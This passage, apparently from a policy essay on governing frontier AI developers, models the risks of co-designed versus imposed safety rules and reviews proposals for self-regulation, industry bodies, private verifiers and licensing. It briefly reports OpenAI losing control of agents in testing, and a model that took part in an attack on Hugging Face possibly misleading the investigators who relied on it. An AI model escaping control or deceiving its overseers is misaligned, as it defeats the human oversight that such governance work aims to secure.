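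The threat of lawsuits does little to correct this, because no developer could pay for a large enough catastrophe. Insurance would not pay for the rest either. According to Thomas, private insurers will cover a nuclear plant for only $500 million, less than the cover on a single airliner.

### Developers that already have the government's ear

In the Vietnam trial, an invitation to comment had its clearest effect on small and medium-sized firms, which officials rarely consult. Leading AI developers, by contrast, already have plenty of access to officials. According to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), OpenAI published a plan for federal AI law in June 2026, the same week its chief executive met congressional leaders. Lau and colleagues describe how the White House gave developers a draft of its voluntary safety standards the following month and asked for feedback. The public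 had still not seen a draft at the end of that month.

A formal seat on a drafting committee is therefore unlikely to make developers feel more respected. If it replaced private meetings, it could make their influence easier to see, but they would probably keep holding those meetings too.

The conditions that favor co-design mostly concern what developers know and how quickly they can act, so they support the better-law mechanism. There is less reason to expect the legitimacy mechanism to work, although having only a few firms might help. Several other conditions make a weak rule more likely, so the result depends on how much strictness a government would give up for better compliance.

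### An example with five developers

Suppose a country has five AI developers. In any year, a developer that evades the safety rule has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, while one that complies with a strict rule has a 0.2% chance. If the government imposes the strict rule, each developer has a 30% chance of evading it. The average yearly risk per developer is then:

0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 0.2% = 0.74%

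Now suppose that letting developers help write the rule halves evasion, to 15%. If the rule stays equally strict, the risk falls to 0.47%. But if the developers weaken the rule so that a firm that complies has a 0.6% chance of causing a catastrophe, the risk rises to 0.81%.

| Rule | Chance that a developer evades it | Yearly risk if it complies | Average yearly risk per developer | Yearly chance of at least one catastrophe among five |
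|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imposed, strict | 30% | 0.2% | 0.74% | 3.6% |
| Co-designed, equally strict | 15% | 0.2% | 0.47% | 2.3% |
| Co-designed, weaker | 15% | 0.6% | 0.81% | 4.0% |

The last column assumes that the developers' risks are independent. For the imposed rule, the chance that all five avoid a catastrophe in a given year is (1 − 0.0074)⁵, or about 96.4%. Over ten years, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 31% under the imposed rule, 21% under the equally strict co-designed rule and 33% under the weaker one.

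The two approaches have the same overall risk when firms that comply with the co-designed rule still have a risk of about 0.52%, since 0.15 × 2% + 0.85 × 0.52% is about 0.74%. The co-designed rule could therefore leave complying firms with up to 2.6 times as much risk as the strict rule does and still be no worse overall.

That margin seems generous, but it depends on co-design halving evasion. In the Vietnam trial, being invited to comment raised measured compliance by only about 5 percentage points. If co-design reduced evasion from 30% to 25%, the break-even risk would be 0.32%. The calculation also assumes that co-design persuades dangerous evaders as often as fairly safe ones. The findings on American plants that promised to police themselves suggest that the most reckless developer may also be the hardest to persuade, in which case co-design would achieve less.

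The size of the risk from an evading firm matters just as much. If evasion carried a 10% yearly risk instead of 2%, the imposed rule would leave an average risk of 3.14% and the weaker co-designed rule 2.01%. Halving evasion would then justify a considerably less strict rule. People may therefore disagree about co-design because they disagree about whether the main danger comes from developers that break the rules or from developers that follow inadequate ones.

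The table simplifies by treating the five developers' risks as independent. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, warns that a trick that defeats one developer's safeguards may also work on similar systems elsewhere. If the risks rise and fall together, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is lower than in the table, but several developers are more likely to fail at once. A single rule that all five helped write could make simultaneous failures even more likely, because the rule would leave out anything they all overlooked.

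### Why a clean record would prove little

Suppose the five developers go six years, or 30 firm-years, without a catastrophe. If the yearly risk per firm is *p*, the chance of such a record is (1 − *p*)³⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 10%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the record would therefore rule out only yearly risks above roughly 10%. All three risks in the table are less than a tenth of that.

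A record of 30 firm-years without a catastrophe would be likely under any of the three rules. The chance is 80% under the imposed rule, 87% under the equally strict co-designed rule and 78% under the weaker one. Even ruling out an annual risk as high as 0.74% would take about 400 firm-years without a catastrophe, or 80 years for five developers. By then, their models would have little in common with today's.

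Researchers would learn more from near misses if every developer had to report them. These near misses include the more than 80 times that OpenAI reportedly lost control of agents during testing. But Mehta notes that the two US agencies best placed to collect such reports, the Bureau of Industry and Security and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, don't have the authority to require them.

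### Requiring a plan

Since accident records can't show which arrangement works best, people who propose ways to oversee AI developers have to rely on evidence from other industries. Their proposals differ in how much of the safety rules the developer writes and who can reject them.

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, favor management-based regulation, which would make each company write and follow its own plan for controlling the risks of its AI. They compare this to a leash, which lets a dog explore but keeps a person in charge. They argue that fixed rules, or "guardrails", are less suited to AI because it has so many uses and ways to go wrong. They would still allow specific rules for well-understood dangers, such as requiring a chatbot to mention a crisis hotline when someone asks how to harm themselves.

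They cite evidence that management-based rules have worked elsewhere. Toxic air pollution fell in American states that made factories plan how to prevent it, and foodborne illness fell after the government required food companies to plan for safety. They also want regulators or other outsiders to audit companies, which might otherwise "go through the motions".

Audits don't fix a weak plan that a company follows faithfully. Coglianese and Crum propose stricter oversight for AI that has already caused trouble, for example by requiring a regulator to approve the company's plan. That makes sense when the first incident is minor, but not when it could kill thousands of people. For catastrophic risks, the regulator would have to approve the plan before anything had gone wrong.

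### Starting with principles and adding rules

Schuett and colleagues would begin with broad legal duties, such as keeping the risks from frontier AI at an acceptable level, and replace them with more specific rules as knowledge improves. They worry that detailed rules written too early would be wrong and give developers no reason to invent better safety measures. Companies might have to submit a safety case before releasing a model, and regulators might work permanently in developers' offices.

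Schuett and colleagues list the assumptions behind this advice, including that regulators have limited expertise and that developers' incentives conflict with the public interest. They admit it is unclear whether the conflict favors principles or rules, because developers might exploit a vague principle or game a specific rule. If critics reject any of the assumptions, they say, a more rule-based approach might be better. The United States began regulating nuclear power that way, with specific rules written by the government's own experts, and later relied more on principles.

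The plan is most vulnerable in its early years. Until the government builds expertise, developers would largely decide what "acceptable" means, and regulators would have too few qualified staff to judge those decisions well. Inspectors who spend every day in a developer's office could learn a lot, but they could also come to see things as the developer does. By the time the government was ready to write specific rules, developers would have built their products around the looser ones and have strong reasons to resist the change.

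### An industry body with government backing

Another option is an industry body similar to INPO. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, which draws lessons from aviation and nuclear power, argues that such bodies can use developers' expertise without burdening them too much. INPO's difficulty in recruiting reactor startups suggests that membership would have to be compulsory, as Thomas proposes.

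Thomas's model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 American stockbroking firms under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Congress would require every large AI developer to join the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body to which all the major American developers except xAI belonged in April 2026. It would then work as follows:

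1. Each developer would have a seat on the Forum's board, alongside independent directors approved by a new federal agency.
2. The Forum would write safety rules, and the agency could reject or change them.
3. Minor updates would take effect at once, but the agency could suspend them.
4. The Forum could fine a developer that broke a rule, suspend its model or, in extreme cases, shut the company down.

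This is close to Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, except that the industry writes the rules together instead of each firm writing its own. It would address the race between developers better than voluntary frameworks do, because all developers would have to meet the same standard and could agree on it without breaking antitrust law. The idea has some political support. According to Lau and colleagues, Bloomberg reported in July 2026 that the Trump administration was considering a watchdog modeled on FINRA.

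The danger is that developers would agree on a standard that all of them could already meet, as oil companies reportedly did through the American Petroleum Institute. A handful of AI developers could reach such an agreement more easily than FINRA's thousands of members. Thomas accepts that having so few members would concentrate power, and would rely on independent directors, whistleblower protection and an agency willing to intervene. Those safeguards would work only if the agency had enough expertise to recognize a weak rule, and the shortage of such expertise is one of the main reasons for involving the industry.

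Thomas also argues that the agency would find a few developers easier to watch than thousands of brokers. This is convincing for breaches, but less convincing for the content of the rules, which five companies can weaken openly if nobody else understands them.

### Licensed private verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed a market for regulation in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and developed the idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set the required results and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, perhaps using AI themselves, and the government would check that they achieved the results.

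*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) builds on this proposal. Its private bodies would develop technical standards, tests and audits for frontier developers. Competition between the bodies would help society discover new ways to govern AI.

These schemes let the government hire expertise it lacks, at private-sector salaries. They also separate the people who write the detailed rules from the companies that must follow them. But a company that can choose its regulator has a reason to choose a lenient one. To prevent this, the government has to catch regulators that are too lenient. It can't do so by counting catastrophes, because a bad regulator's clients would probably have as clean a record as a good one's for many years. Thomas adds that to check the regulators' work in other ways, the government would have to develop and run its own tests,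 which would duplicate much of what it was paying them to do.

Supporters of the idea tend not to address this problem. Andrew Freedman, who runs the organization Fathom, called for verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes" in a statement published by Capitol Releases. Such accountability could work for common harms, such as chatbots giving dangerous medical advice, but not for a disaster that has never happened.

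Lawmakers have adopted parts of the idea, though mostly for checking compliance and not for writing rules. California's SB 813 (reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) requires a state agency to set up a system by 2028 for designating expert "independent verification organizations". Developers can choose whether to use them. A developer may pay the organization that assesses it, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The organization still has a reason to please the developer, as Gujarat's auditors had with the plants that hired them. The agency must also consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so the industry will help decide how verifiers work.

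A New York State Senate bill would accredit outsiders to check whether developers had followed their own frameworks. These checks would make violations easier to detect but would not strengthen a weak framework.

In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would create a Commerce Department official who could license independent assessors. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, quotes a congressman who says that both large developers and safety advocates support outside audits. Developers may support audits because they expect to pass them, or because they prefer an auditor to a regulator that can refuse permission.

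The investigation of OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face shows how dependent outside verifiers can become on the developer they are checking. According to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), OpenAI gave the investigators about $400,000 worth of free computing credits, which they used in the investigation. They had so many messages to read that they relied on an OpenAI model, a version of which had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. A central fund that paid verifiers and assigned them to developers, as in the Gujarat experiment, would remove the financial dependence. The European Union has taken a partial step in this direction with a panel of 60 publicly appointed experts, whose alerts can trigger an official investigation.

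### Government licensing

Under a licensing system, a developer would need the government's permission before it trained or released a powerful model. Developers once showed some interest in this. OpenAI publicly advocated licensing in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, considered licensing, and its 24 contributors included researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

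Belfield suggests introducing licensing in stages. Companies would first notify the government before training a very large model, then submit a risk assessment similar to the safety cases that nuclear plants write, and eventually wait for approval to train it. Later, they would also need approval to release the model. Governments already require permission for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. They could enforce AI licensing by denying advanced chips to companies that refused to take part.

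This system would identify dangerous models by the computing power used to train them. Belfield concedes that this approach would make less sense if better algorithms reduced the computing power a frontier model needs, and algorithms have since improved quickly. A license could instead depend on what a model can do, but developers often learn that only after training the model.

A more basic objection to licensing is that an agency that knows less than the applicant may approve whatever the applicant says is safe. The government certified the Boeing 737 MAX while relying heavily on Boeing's own employees. Licensing can become co-design in practice if developers supply all the evidence and suggest how to interpret it. It could also favor the largest developers, which can afford the most persuasive applications. Mistaken refusals would keep useful models from the public.

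Even so, an agency that knows little is better off under licensing than under a law that makes it prove danger before it can step in. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", but the government might not recognize such a risk in time. A licensing agency could refuse permission because the developer had not shown that its model was safe. Britain's offshore regulator similarly got oil companies to promise improvements before it accepted their safety cases.
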